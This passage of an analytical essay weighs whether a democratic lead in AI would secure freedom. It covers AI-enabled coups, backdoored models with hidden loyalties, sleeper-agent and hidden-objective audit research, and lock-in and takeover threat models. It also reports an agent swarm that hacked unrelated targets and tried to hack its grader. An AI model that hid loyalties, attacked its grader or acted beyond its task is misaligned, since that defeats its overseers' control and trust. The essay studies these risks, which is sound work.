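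Amodei lists undemocratic countries with large data centres among the actors most likely to misuse AI. In a July 2025 memo to his staff, published by *Wired*, he opposed building large training centres in the Gulf because they could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies, but said that Anthropic would seek investment from the region. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic that September. Investing in an AI company may give a ruler less control than having chips on his own territory, but he still shares in the company's success.

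The coalition the US government has formed looks even less like a group of democracies. In December 2025, the US launched Pax Silica, an agreement to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Japan, South Korea and Britain joined, followed by Qatar and the UAE in January 2026. If such a coalition won, the winners would include several governments that their citizens can't vote out.

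A stricter coalition would have a different problem, because an engineered disease or an out-of-control AI wouldn't stop at its borders. Ryan (2026) argues this in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, though he accepts most of Amodei's account of the dangers. Inspectors need to see what is happening in distrusted countries, and those countries are more likely to accept rules they helped write. Nuclear-age treaties included rivals for this reason. Ryan concedes that checking compliance would be hard, citing the collapse of negotiations on biological weapons inspections in 2001, but thinks this is a reason to start early. He also notes that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as places that might receive some of the benefits.

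### The view from other countries

Many people outside the United States and China object that they will be dependent whichever country leads. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, argues that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build, test and govern AI. In *The New Empire of AI* (2024), the South African researcher Rachel Adams contends that AI is widening the gap between rich and poor countries, with Africans supplying data, minerals and badly paid labour for systems that mostly enrich others. On this view, a free press in the leading country doesn't help other countries much if the profits and decisions stay there.

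US allies have reasons to worry too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Such an order applies to citizens of allies such as Canada as well as to Chinese citizens. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* had already warned that unclear export controls and trade disputes were driving friendly countries to replace American technology with their own, even when their own was worse.

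Whether a country holds elections evidently doesn't determine which side it takes on AI. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, wants to work with other democracies without simply following the United States. He told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies on AI so that it wouldn't have to choose "between hegemons and hyperscalers" (the giant American cloud companies). Brazil, India and South Africa, which also hold elections, joined China and the UAE at a 2025 BRICS summit in calling for the United Nations to lead on AI rules.

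Some governments have picked whichever model suits them. Singapore, a close American security partner and a member of Pax Silica, has a national programme that builds language models for Southeast Asia. In November 2025 the programme released a version based on Alibaba's Qwen, after earlier ones based on models from Meta and Google. Its engineers trained the model further in languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Burmese, and they can change the base model again when a better one appears.

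## Whether a democracy in the lead would stay one, and what would last

The claim that democracies should lead in AI is about which countries hold the technology at a given moment. The claim that democratic values will prevail is about how governments will treat people long afterwards. Germany was a democracy in the 1920s and arguably led the world in physics, so Hitler gained control of a leading scientific country without having to catch up with one. Germany had been a dictatorship for more than five years when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938.

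He also weakened it by driving out Jewish physicists and many others, some of whom later worked on the American atomic bomb. Someone who seized power in a country that led in AI might avoid that loss. Researchers could still leave, but the trained models would stay behind, and if those models could do most of the research, the country might keep its lead.

### How a small group could seize power

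*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people take over even an established democracy. Coups have so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. The researchers worry most about AI that is openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the best AI.

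A government could legally build AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of state. It might replace officials, analysts and eventually soldiers with AI to save money, and design the systems to follow the head of state's orders. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left their jobs. The next official in line carried out the order, but the departures caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned within ten months. A justice department staffed by obedient AI would have dismissed the prosecutor without any officials leaving in protest.

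Giving an AI model a hidden loyalty would take more skill. The head of an AI company, or a few engineers with the right access, could train a model to serve them while behaving normally in tests. If the company used that model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on. After several generations of models, armies, ministries and companies might all be running systems that would side with the same few people in a crisis.

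Experiments suggest that developers could train a model this way. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But auditors can sometimes find a concealed goal. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes how four teams investigated a model that had one. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could question the model but couldn't examine its weights or training data, did not. Companies and governments decide whether outside inspectors can examine a model's weights and training data.

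Exclusive access might begin without bad intentions. If one project automated AI research and pulled far ahead, its leaders would have the equivalent of an enormous staff of strategists, hackers and lawyers, and outsiders might not know what that staff could do. Withholding a dangerous model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, can be a sensible precaution, but it also leaves the model's power with the company and whichever officials it admits.

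Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules against AI helping anyone seize power, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing advanced AI among institutions that are supposed to check one another. They also propose that armed forces buy AI from several developers. A contract that allows "any lawful use", the Pentagon's preferred wording, doesn't permit a coup, but a model that relies on its user's word about what is lawful wouldn't prevent one.

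### Governments that no longer need their citizens

A democracy could also decay without anyone plotting against it. In its introduction to an interview with Davidson, 80,000 Hours' *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* says that democracy flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because countries needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, but AGI may reverse this.

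Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues develop a similar idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise most of its money from the companies that owned the AI, and a general strike would do it little harm. Elections might continue, but politicians would have more reason to please those companies and less to please voters. The companies could then use their influence to win laws that let them automate more, which would weaken voters further, even if nobody intended that result.

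*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) describes a closely related problem, named after the "resource curse" of some oil states. A ruler who lives on oil revenue can neglect schools and hospitals, because the money arrives whether or not the population is healthy and educated. Income from AI could have the same effect.

The evidence about oil is mixed. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic, even after accounting for income. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who had followed countries over long periods, some from 1800, reported that growing reliance on oil and minerals didn't generally make a country more autocratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its first big oil field in 1969, and it remains one. If the institutions in place before the money arrives determine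 who benefits from it, that is a reason to want advanced AI to arrive first in a democracy.

However, Norway still needs its citizens. Oil replaced some of its tax revenue, whereas AI could replace taxpayers, workers and soldiers at once. This could also happen in China, where the government has relied for decades on the skills of hundreds of millions of workers. If both governments stopped depending on their people, Americans would at least still have their votes, while Chinese workers would have lost their main source of influence.

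### Recent democratic decline

Many democracies were weakening before AI could do any of this. Freedom House found that 54 countries became less free in 2025 and 35 became freer. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries moving towards autocracy and 18 towards democracy. The United States dropped from 20th to 51st place out of 179 countries on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index and is back at about its 1965 level. A comparable decline took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about ten in India under Narendra Modi.

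Congress's role weakened most. The American score for legislative limits on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, while the score for judicial limits fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. President Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all of them on minor matters.

V-Dem reassesses the quality of elections only in election years, so its 2025 figure reflects the 2024 vote, which it considers free and fair. Its next scores will include the November 2026 midterms. About three months before the midterms, Pew Research Center's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections’ fairness and accuracy* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans expected a fair and accurate vote, down from 61% ahead of the 2024 elections.

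Much of this evidence depends on experts' opinions, which may have become too gloomy. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators also think the project's annual report exaggerates the worldwide trend. In a commentary printed with the report, they object to its "inflated language" and point out that the average country's score on the liberal index fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025. But they agree with the report about the United States, which they say had the largest annual decline in its history.

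The speed of that decline matters for AI policy. Anthropic hopes that democracies can gain a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability. If restraints on an American president can weaken this much in 12 months, the United States could gain such a lead and have a different kind of government by the time it uses it. Its European allies have been steadier, but they build few frontier models. According to Democracy Without Borders, the average score of European Union countries on Freedom House's 100-point scale fell by four points in 20 years, compared with 12 for the United States.

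### What makes a takeover harder

The United States is still very different from China, where the Communist Party controls the army, the courts and the press. Anyone who wanted to rule America without limits would have to defeat or evade several institutions that no single person commands.

Courts have blocked many provisions of a March 2025 executive order in which Trump tried to change how Americans register and vote. When the Supreme Court restricted his tariffs, he insulted the justices and got around the ruling with a new 10% tariff, but he still needed the authority of a different law to impose it.

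The federal system helps too, because the states run elections and can refuse Washington in a way that a Chinese province couldn't refuse Beijing. Nord and colleagues report that the Justice Department requested election records and voter lists from nearly every state, then sued the 24 that refused.

Elections can also reverse a decline. By V-Dem's count, countries have reversed about 70% of the episodes of democratic decline in the current worldwide wave, often around the end of the first electoral cycle. Polish voters removed a government that had weakened the courts and the media, and Brazilian voters removed Jair Bolsonaro. Recovery can be slow, though. Poland's democracy score is still below its 2015 level, and its new government has struggled to undo some of the previous government's changes.

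Rich democracies have rarely collapsed. In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. V-Dem has since stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy, although Hungary is much richer than Argentina was then. If wealth protected democracy because rich economies needed skilled citizens, AI could remove that protection while making a country richer.

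Competition between AI companies is a newer safeguard. The leading American developers are close in capability, so if one company's model were secretly loyal to a president or chief executive, people with different interests would have built other models of similar ability. An auditor could use one company's AI to look for hidden loyalties in another's. China also has many AI companies, but all of them answer to the Communist Party.

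Some plans for beating China would remove this safeguard. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to bring AGI development into a national project by 2027 or 2028. Such a project might keep Chinese spies out, but it would also give one chain of command exclusive access to the world's best AI, which is one of the conditions Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear.

### How a regime could become permanent

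Dictatorships have so far always ended or changed, sometimes only after decades. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could make it technically possible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. They reason that because computers can copy information exactly and correct errors in the copies, an AI's values needn't drift as human values do from one generation to the next. A regime's founders could store an AI that understood what they wanted. Later officials, human or artificial, could consult it whenever a rule was unclear, and reset any working copy whose values had begun to change. If AI also ran the army and the police, dissenters would have no means of rebelling.

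The table applies this reasoning to some common ways in which regimes have ended.

| What has ended regimes | How AI could prevent it |
| --- | --- |
| A ruler's death and a fight over the succession | AI systems go on following the ruler's instructions |
| Coups by insiders | AI replaces the insiders or watches them |
| Popular uprisings | AI finds the organisers and controls the crowds |
| Successors with new ideas | AI compares each candidate's views with the founders' |
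| Defeat by another state | AI provides military superiority or a reliable deterrent |

In 1985 the Soviet Union had a huge army, nuclear weapons and an effective secret police, but its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, believed in reform. A system that compared every candidate's views with Stalin's would have kept him from the top. Insiders are a danger to most autocrats. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that regime insiders removed about two thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. AI that was loyal to one person could therefore make a Chinese leader independent of the Party as well as of the public.

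All this assumes that technical alignment works extremely well. If it doesn't, the institution might preserve values that nobody chose. The institution would also have to be safe from outside attack, either because it was dominant or because the other great powers had agreed to it. Holden Karnofsky had argued that lock-in could make this century the most important in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he listed it among the weakest parts of his case. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. The later *AGI and Lock-in* fills part of that gap, but it covers what would be possible, not what rulers are likely to do.

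A regime could become permanent at home without dominating the world. North Korea leads in almost nothing, but its nuclear weapons make it reasonably safe from invasion. If a nuclear-armed autocracy obtained AI good enough to replace its enforcers, it could secure itself against its own people even with models a year or two behind America's. An American lead might protect other countries from such a regime, but it wouldn't by itself free the people living under it.

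Even without lock-in, a free country can't count on staying free forever. Of the 87 countries that Freedom House rated Free in 2005, 76 (about 87%) stayed Free throughout the next two decades. If a country had that chance of staying free through every 20-year period, its chance of staying free for a century would be 0.87⁵, or about one half, and its chance of staying free for a thousand years would be about one in a thousand. This is a crude estimate, because some democracies are much more stable than others.

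Countries that lose their freedom can regain it, as Poland and Brazil have begun to do, but lock-in would remove that possibility. The leading country's political condition in the few years when lock-in first becomes possible could therefore matter more than its record over the previous two centuries.

Locking in a democracy would also be dangerous. If Americans had made their laws and values permanent in 1790, they would have made slavery permanent. A lasting democracy worth having would need to protect people's ability to change their minds, while preventing anyone from using that freedom to abolish elections.

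### How good a Chinese-led future might be

Some utilitarians, who judge outcomes only by how well lives go, argue that the average person might live fairly well if the Chinese Communist Party gained lasting control of the world's most powerful AI. In the late 1970s China's income per person was well below the average for sub-Saharan Africa. The Party has since presided over one of the fastest reductions in poverty in history and has eliminated malaria, which democratic India has not. The worst economic disasters of Communist rule, such as the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward of 1958, came partly from bad information and bad planning. Very capable AI might prevent such mistakes and let a planned economy rival a market one.

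Repression might also ease. A government censors its critics because it fears losing power. If everyone knew that rebellion was impossible, and drones could stop any violence harmlessly, the rulers might let people say what they liked.

On this view, the main harm would be to moral progress. The campaigns against slavery and for women's votes began with small groups that most people at the time thought absurd or dangerous. Those groups could write, organise and persuade others, though often at great risk. A one-party state with perfect surveillance could stop the next such movement before most people had heard of it. That might not make the average life bad, but it could keep a decent civilisation from ever becoming a much better one. If the future contained enormous numbers of animals, or of AI systems able to suffer, the harm from never learning to care about them could outweigh everything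 else.

However, moral progress is not exclusive to Western countries, which still farm billions of animals in terrible conditions. China's Communist government banned forced marriage and concubinage in 1950, within a year of taking power. Pluralism also has dangers, since a world of self-governing communities with vast computing power could include some very cruel ones that nobody would have the authority to stop.

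A more basic weakness of the welfare case for a Chinese-led future is that it assumes a government with nothing to fear from its people would still provide for them. The argument about the intelligence curse applies here too. A government secure enough to have no reason to censor people may also have less reason to feed and house them well. Their welfare would then depend on whether the rulers and their successors happened to be generous.

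### Whether a secure government would relax

China's recent history is discouraging. The country became far richer and stronger after Xi Jinping became Party leader in 2012, and its government tightened controls on speech, religion and the internet. In 2025 officials cracked down on protests that Freedom House describes as small but multiplying. Still, these are the actions of a government that thinks it could fall. No government has ever been as secure as AI might make one, so we can't tell from history how such a government would behave.

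If the Party did relax, people could complain about a policy but couldn't remove the officials responsible for it, so free speech would be much less useful for correcting mistakes than in a democracy. The new freedom would still matter a lot to a novelist, or to a Uyghur family that wanted to pray without police attention.

### Foreigners under an American lead

It is unfair to compare China at its worst with an idealised America. If a president or an AI company seized permanent power, the United States would also be a closed system. Courts and rival parties might no longer matter, and the outcome would again depend on the characters of a few people. Anyone able to seize such power would have spent years seeking it, which is some reason to doubt their character.

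Even if American democracy survived, most of the world's people would have no vote in its elections. In early 2025 the Trump administration ended over 90% of the contracts of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. Patients abroad who relied on clinics it funded had no say in that decision, and most had no say in setting up the aid either. An American lead in AI could leave billions of people similarly dependent on American elections.

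Some replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a post by a citizen of neither country, address this problem. One commenter wrote that Americans at least argue about what they owe the rest of the world, and that "America First" is controversial among American intellectuals. In the commenter's limited experience, people in China were confused about what other kind of policy a country could have. Another, who wanted an elected world parliament, thought that many Americans might accept one and that the Communist Party never would. These are individuals' impressions, and they concern what Americans might choose to do, which a foreigner would have no way to enforce.

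American institutions give foreigners some indirect protection, which would last only as long as the institutions do. A free press can expose abuses overseas, some foreigners can sue in American courts, and a new president can reverse a policy.

### What Taiwan shows

Taiwan is strong evidence against treating the question as a contest between Chinese and Western values, as some comparisons do. Most of its people have Chinese ancestors, speak Chinese languages and share much of China's cultural heritage. Yet Taiwan has had regular, peaceful transfers of power since 2000 and scored 93 out of 100 in Freedom House's latest report, second in Asia only to Japan, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported. That score, made up of 38 of 40 points for political rights and 55 of 60 for civil liberties, is far above China's and well above America's. Taiwan was also the first place in Asia to legalise same-sex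 marriage, in 2019, which suggests that open institutions can produce moral change in a society with Chinese traditions.

Hong Kong has moved in the opposite direction. Beijing imposed a national security law on it in 2020 and jailed many opposition leaders in the years that followed, though the city's culture had not suddenly changed. Hong Kong is now in the bottom 40% of places on V-Dem's liberal index, while Taiwan is in the top 20%.

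Comparing two places can't prove a general rule, and Taiwan is small, spent 50 years under Japanese rule and depends on American protection. Still, the contrast between Taiwan and China makes it likely that the danger in a Chinese lead comes mostly from the Party's monopoly on power. If China became a democracy before anyone could lock in a regime, much of the case against a Chinese lead would disappear.

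Taiwan also offers evidence on whether autocrats loosen their control. The Kuomintang, the party that ruled it alone for decades, ended martial law in 1987 after 38 years and later gave up power when it lost an election. But it did so under pressure from an illegal opposition party organising at home and from its American protectors, who wanted reform. A regime that AI had made secure could ignore both.

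### Liberty for its own sake, or welfare alone

How bad a permanent Chinese-led order would be depends partly on whether freedom matters in itself or only because it helps people live well. The table compares the two views.

| Possible outcome | If liberty matters in itself | If only welfare matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A permanent one-party state whose people are rich and content | A great loss | Possibly good, but worse than a freer future if moral progress stops |
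| Persecution of a small minority in a vast population | A grave wrong, whatever the size of the majority | Bad, but a small part of the total |
| A generous American dictatorship | Roughly as bad as a Chinese one | Possibly better than a stingy democracy |
| A democracy that keeps changing its mind | Good, even if some choices make people worse off | Good only if the choices improve over time |

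The second row shows why many people reject a view that counts only total welfare. On that view, the treatment of the Uyghurs would hardly affect the value of a future containing trillions of people. Someone who thinks individuals have rights would say this treatment counts heavily against the government responsible, however many other people it makes happy.

The case for a democratic lead is simplest for people who value liberty in itself. They can object to permanent one-party rule without predicting how well its subjects would live. People who care only about welfare have to show that free societies are better at finding and correcting their mistakes, and that the leading democracy would remain free long enough for that advantage to matter. For them, a permanent dictatorship in Washington could be worse than one in Beijing if the ruler in Washington shared less of the wealth.

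## Whether racing for the lead is worth the risk of losing control

The case for democratic leadership assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to control it. If nobody can, the builder's form of government hardly matters, and racing for the lead could be a catastrophic mistake for a democracy because it leaves less time for safety work.

### The case that nobody wins

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) calls the contest between the United States and China a "suicide race" because both sides lose everything if either wins, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West scales up quickly to stay ahead, he expects China to do the same and both to cut corners on safety.

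Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also believe that very capable AI could take over, but predict that their side will keep control. He challenges anyone who agrees with them to publish a plan for keeping control. He argues that a company with a good plan would have little reason to keep it secret, because if it lost the race, it would want the winner's AI to be under control too.

The worry about losing control comes from how developers train models. Training rewards a model for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. A model might therefore behave well in training and differently afterwards, especially if it can tell when someone is testing it, as frontier models often can. More power and resources would help with almost any goal, so an AI could be dangerous to people without hating them.

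In August 2026 OpenAI published a report on a swarm of its agents that had hacked targets including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei thinks that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

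In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They apply this argument to treaties in an online supplement, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, arguing that no government that understood the danger would want to be the first to build it. But they concede that some governments might gamble if they believed there was a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

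Whether racing for the lead is worth the risk depends a lot on how likely loss of control is, and experts disagree. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. It also cites a review from the same year that found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that it didn't exist. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats Yudkowsky and Soares's argument as unproven.

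### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons to fear the race. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but an AI that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. The advance would also have to be sudden, because rivals could keep up with a gradual one, and a sudden advance would leave engineers very little time to develop new methods of control. The paper takes no position on how likely loss of control is.

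Racing for the lead could also start a war. If China thought an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack the data centres first. Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because China could keep pace if its spies got in and would have more reason to attack if they didn't. Even a project that avoided both war and loss of control would give a few Americans enormous power, which could end the democracy the project was supposed to protect.

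Katzke and Futerman therefore model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. The table uses their illustrative numbers for how much a state values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
| We race | 2 | 1 |

Suppose we think the rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p to us, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This threshold is low, which is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect.

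However, the result depends on the value of 2 given to building superintelligence while the rival holds back. That value is low because they expect racing to end in war, loss of control or tyranny. A president who trusted the engineers might value sole possession at 12, and would then prefer to race whatever the rival did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, but leaders would act on such a model only if they believed in the danger.

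Inspections may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman hoped. They argue that a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that satellites could see, and that inspectors could tell it apart from ordinary commercial AI. The data centres are visible, but companies now train their most capable models for ordinary customers. An inspector would therefore have to judge how capable the next model was going to be, which is much harder than spotting a data centre.

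### Whether China is racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction". In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that the story that China is racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that the government mainly wanted AI to help the economy.

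Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026), based on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, gives more evidence that China isn't racing to build AGI. China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power for one big project. Private investment in AI is also much lower in China, at $12.4 billion in 2025 compared with $285.9 billion in the United States.

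American companies have often cited competition with China to argue for funding or against regulation. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests, warned that it would let China take the lead.

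The heads of several Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. A company can overtake a rival that stops, even if it doesn't think of itself as racing. The United States could therefore lose its lead during a long pause, even if Beijing has no interest in superintelligence.

Still, Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument matters because a government that isn't racing should be easier to reach an agreement with, and talk of a race could provoke it into racing. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just after America published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

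### Whether a lead buys time

Aschenbrenner argues that the United States could "cash in" part of a comfortable lead by slowing down at the most dangerous moment. This is reasonable, but it depends on the leader being willing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has declared that it intends to dominate AI while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warning that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind. To slow down in time, a government that had just won a race by treating every delay as a danger would have to change its habits very quickly.

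The present lead is also too short. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. The United States can't delay that long without losing its three-month lead in model capability. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk proposing a global treaty, similarly argues that racing ahead of China gains only a couple of months. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to achieve by 2028 would be about enough, but only if democracies used nearly all of it for safety work.

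Racing faster also doesn't necessarily lengthen the lead. An article in Lawfare points out that companies quickly copy, distil and reverse-engineer each other's AI, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Chip controls avoid this problem because they slow China down without speeding America up.

An American lead over China can allow American companies to slow down only if something also restrains competition among them. If OpenAI stopped development for six months, Anthropic and Google would overtake it long before China caught up.

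### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how these considerations fit together. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a future in which a democracy leads in AI is worth 1, one in which an autocracy leads is worth v, and one in which people lose control of AI is worth 0. If the democracies race, people have a 0.7 chance of keeping control, and if they keep it, a democracy has a 0.9 chance of leading. If the democracies slow down, the first chance rises to 0.9, but the second falls to 0.6.

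The expected value of each choice is the chance of keeping control multiplied by the average value of what follows:

Racing: 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1v) = 0.63 + 0.07v

Slowing: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.54 + 0.36v

Racing is better if 0.63 + 0.07v is greater than 0.54 + 0.36v, which is true when v is below about 0.31. Racing is worth the risk only if you think a future led by an autocracy would be worth less than about a third as much as one led by a democracy.

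Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the leading democracy becomes an autocracy. A democratic lead is then worth 0.8 + 0.2v instead of 1:

Racing: 0.7 × [0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2v) + 0.1v] = 0.504 + 0.196v

Slowing: 0.9 × [0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2v) + 0.4v] = 0.432 + 0.468v

Racing is better if 0.072 > 0.272v. The threshold for v falls to about 0.26 because winning the race is less likely to lead to a lasting democracy.

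The table shows how other changes to the original example affect the threshold.

| Change | Racing is better if v is below |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.31 |
| Racing keeps control with chance 0.85 instead of 0.7 | 0.82 |
| Racing keeps control with chance 0.6 | 0 |
| Slowing leaves democracies a 0.7 chance of leading instead of 0.6 | 0 |
| The leading democracy becomes an autocracy with chance 0.3 after racing, 0.1 after slowing | −0.29 |

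Whether racing is worthwhile depends heavily on how much it adds to the danger. If racing lowers the chance of keeping control by only five percentage points, even someone who thinks an autocratic lead would be fairly good should race. If it lowers the chance by 30 points, racing is better only for someone who thinks an autocratic lead would be worse than losing control altogether. The last row applies to people who, like Katzke and Futerman, expect a hurried and secret project to damage democracy at home.

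People also disagree about v. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that cares only about its own survival and so regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, which makes v zero. It will accept a 10% chance of losing control to avoid a 20% chance that China gets superintelligence first. By contrast, when the physicist Arthur Compton considered the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". His view puts v well above zero even for a Nazi victory. Someone who expects a locked-in dictatorship to torture its subjects forever could reasonably make v negative.

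A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over which risk is worse. In the commenter's view, supporters of the entente strategy fear permanent authoritarianism more than loss of control, while most people who worry about AI safety fear loss of control more.

The example leaves out war and holds China's behaviour fixed. If China slowed down whenever the United States did, democracies might keep both the 0.9 chance of control and the 0.9 chance of leading. Slowing would then be worth 0.81 + 0.09v, which is more than racing is worth for any positive v. Whether the two countries can reach an agreement therefore matters a great deal.

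### Which state would be more careful

The example so far assumes both states are equally good at keeping control. If an autocracy in the lead kept control only half the time, the threshold for racing would rise from 0.31 to 0.6, because slowing down would give a careless rival more chances to lead.

American developers publish much more about safety than Chinese ones. The leading American developers release a system card with each major model, and after the Hugging Face incident an independent evaluator, METR, investigated what OpenAI's agents had done. Anthropic found that few leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation by 2025. But a developer can publish more without being more careful. We know about OpenAI's swarm of agents because OpenAI reported it, and if something similar happened in a Chinese laboratory, foreigners might never find out.

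Most American safety promises are also voluntary. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to train models only if it could guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. China requires developers to test models before offering them to the public, but the tests mostly check the content of the models' answers, so a model could pass them all and still escape its developer's control. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see signs of wider concern in China, including work on a general AI law, the leadership's 2024 call for an "AI security oversight system", and the launch in February 2025 of a Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

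There is little sign so far that training Chinese models to give false accounts of politics makes them better at deception in general, as some people fear. In LieCraft, a game with hidden roles, the American models Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o deceived other players better than any of the Chinese models did, though all of these models are now old.

There is also an argument that China would be the safer country to have in the lead. It draws on Victor Shih, an expert on China's political system, and rests on the claim that the Communist Party is preoccupied with staying in power. Highly capable AI systems that might stop obeying would threaten the Party, much as an invasion would. The Party already has the power to inspect AI companies and order them to stop. The more it cares about keeping power, the more likely it might be to shut down a dangerous system early.

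The Chinese government has been willing to give up some speed in AI for other goals. It turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, apparently to protect its own chip industry. It has also publicised court rulings in favour of workers whose employers had replaced them with AI, which makes AI less profitable to adopt. But neither decision shows that officials could recognise a dangerous model.

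Even a ruling party that is desperate to keep control may be slow to learn that it is losing it, because officials in an autocracy may be blamed for the problems they report. In 1983, Soviet engineers noticed a dangerous flaw in the control rods used at Chernobyl, but nobody properly warned the operators before the reactor exploded in 1986. The government then said nothing in public until a Swedish power station detected the radiation.

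The start of the Covid-19 pandemic fits both arguments. Police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang in January 2020 for warning colleagues about a new illness. Less than three weeks later, the government locked down the city of 11 million people. It was slow to listen, but then acted faster and more forcefully than most democracies could have. The delay did harm, and a similar delay in responding to a rapidly improving AI might be too long.

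Americans can raise an alarm in public. On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). One of the posts had 172 million views. In China, Coxon would probably have had to warn the Party privately and hope that the right official would listen.

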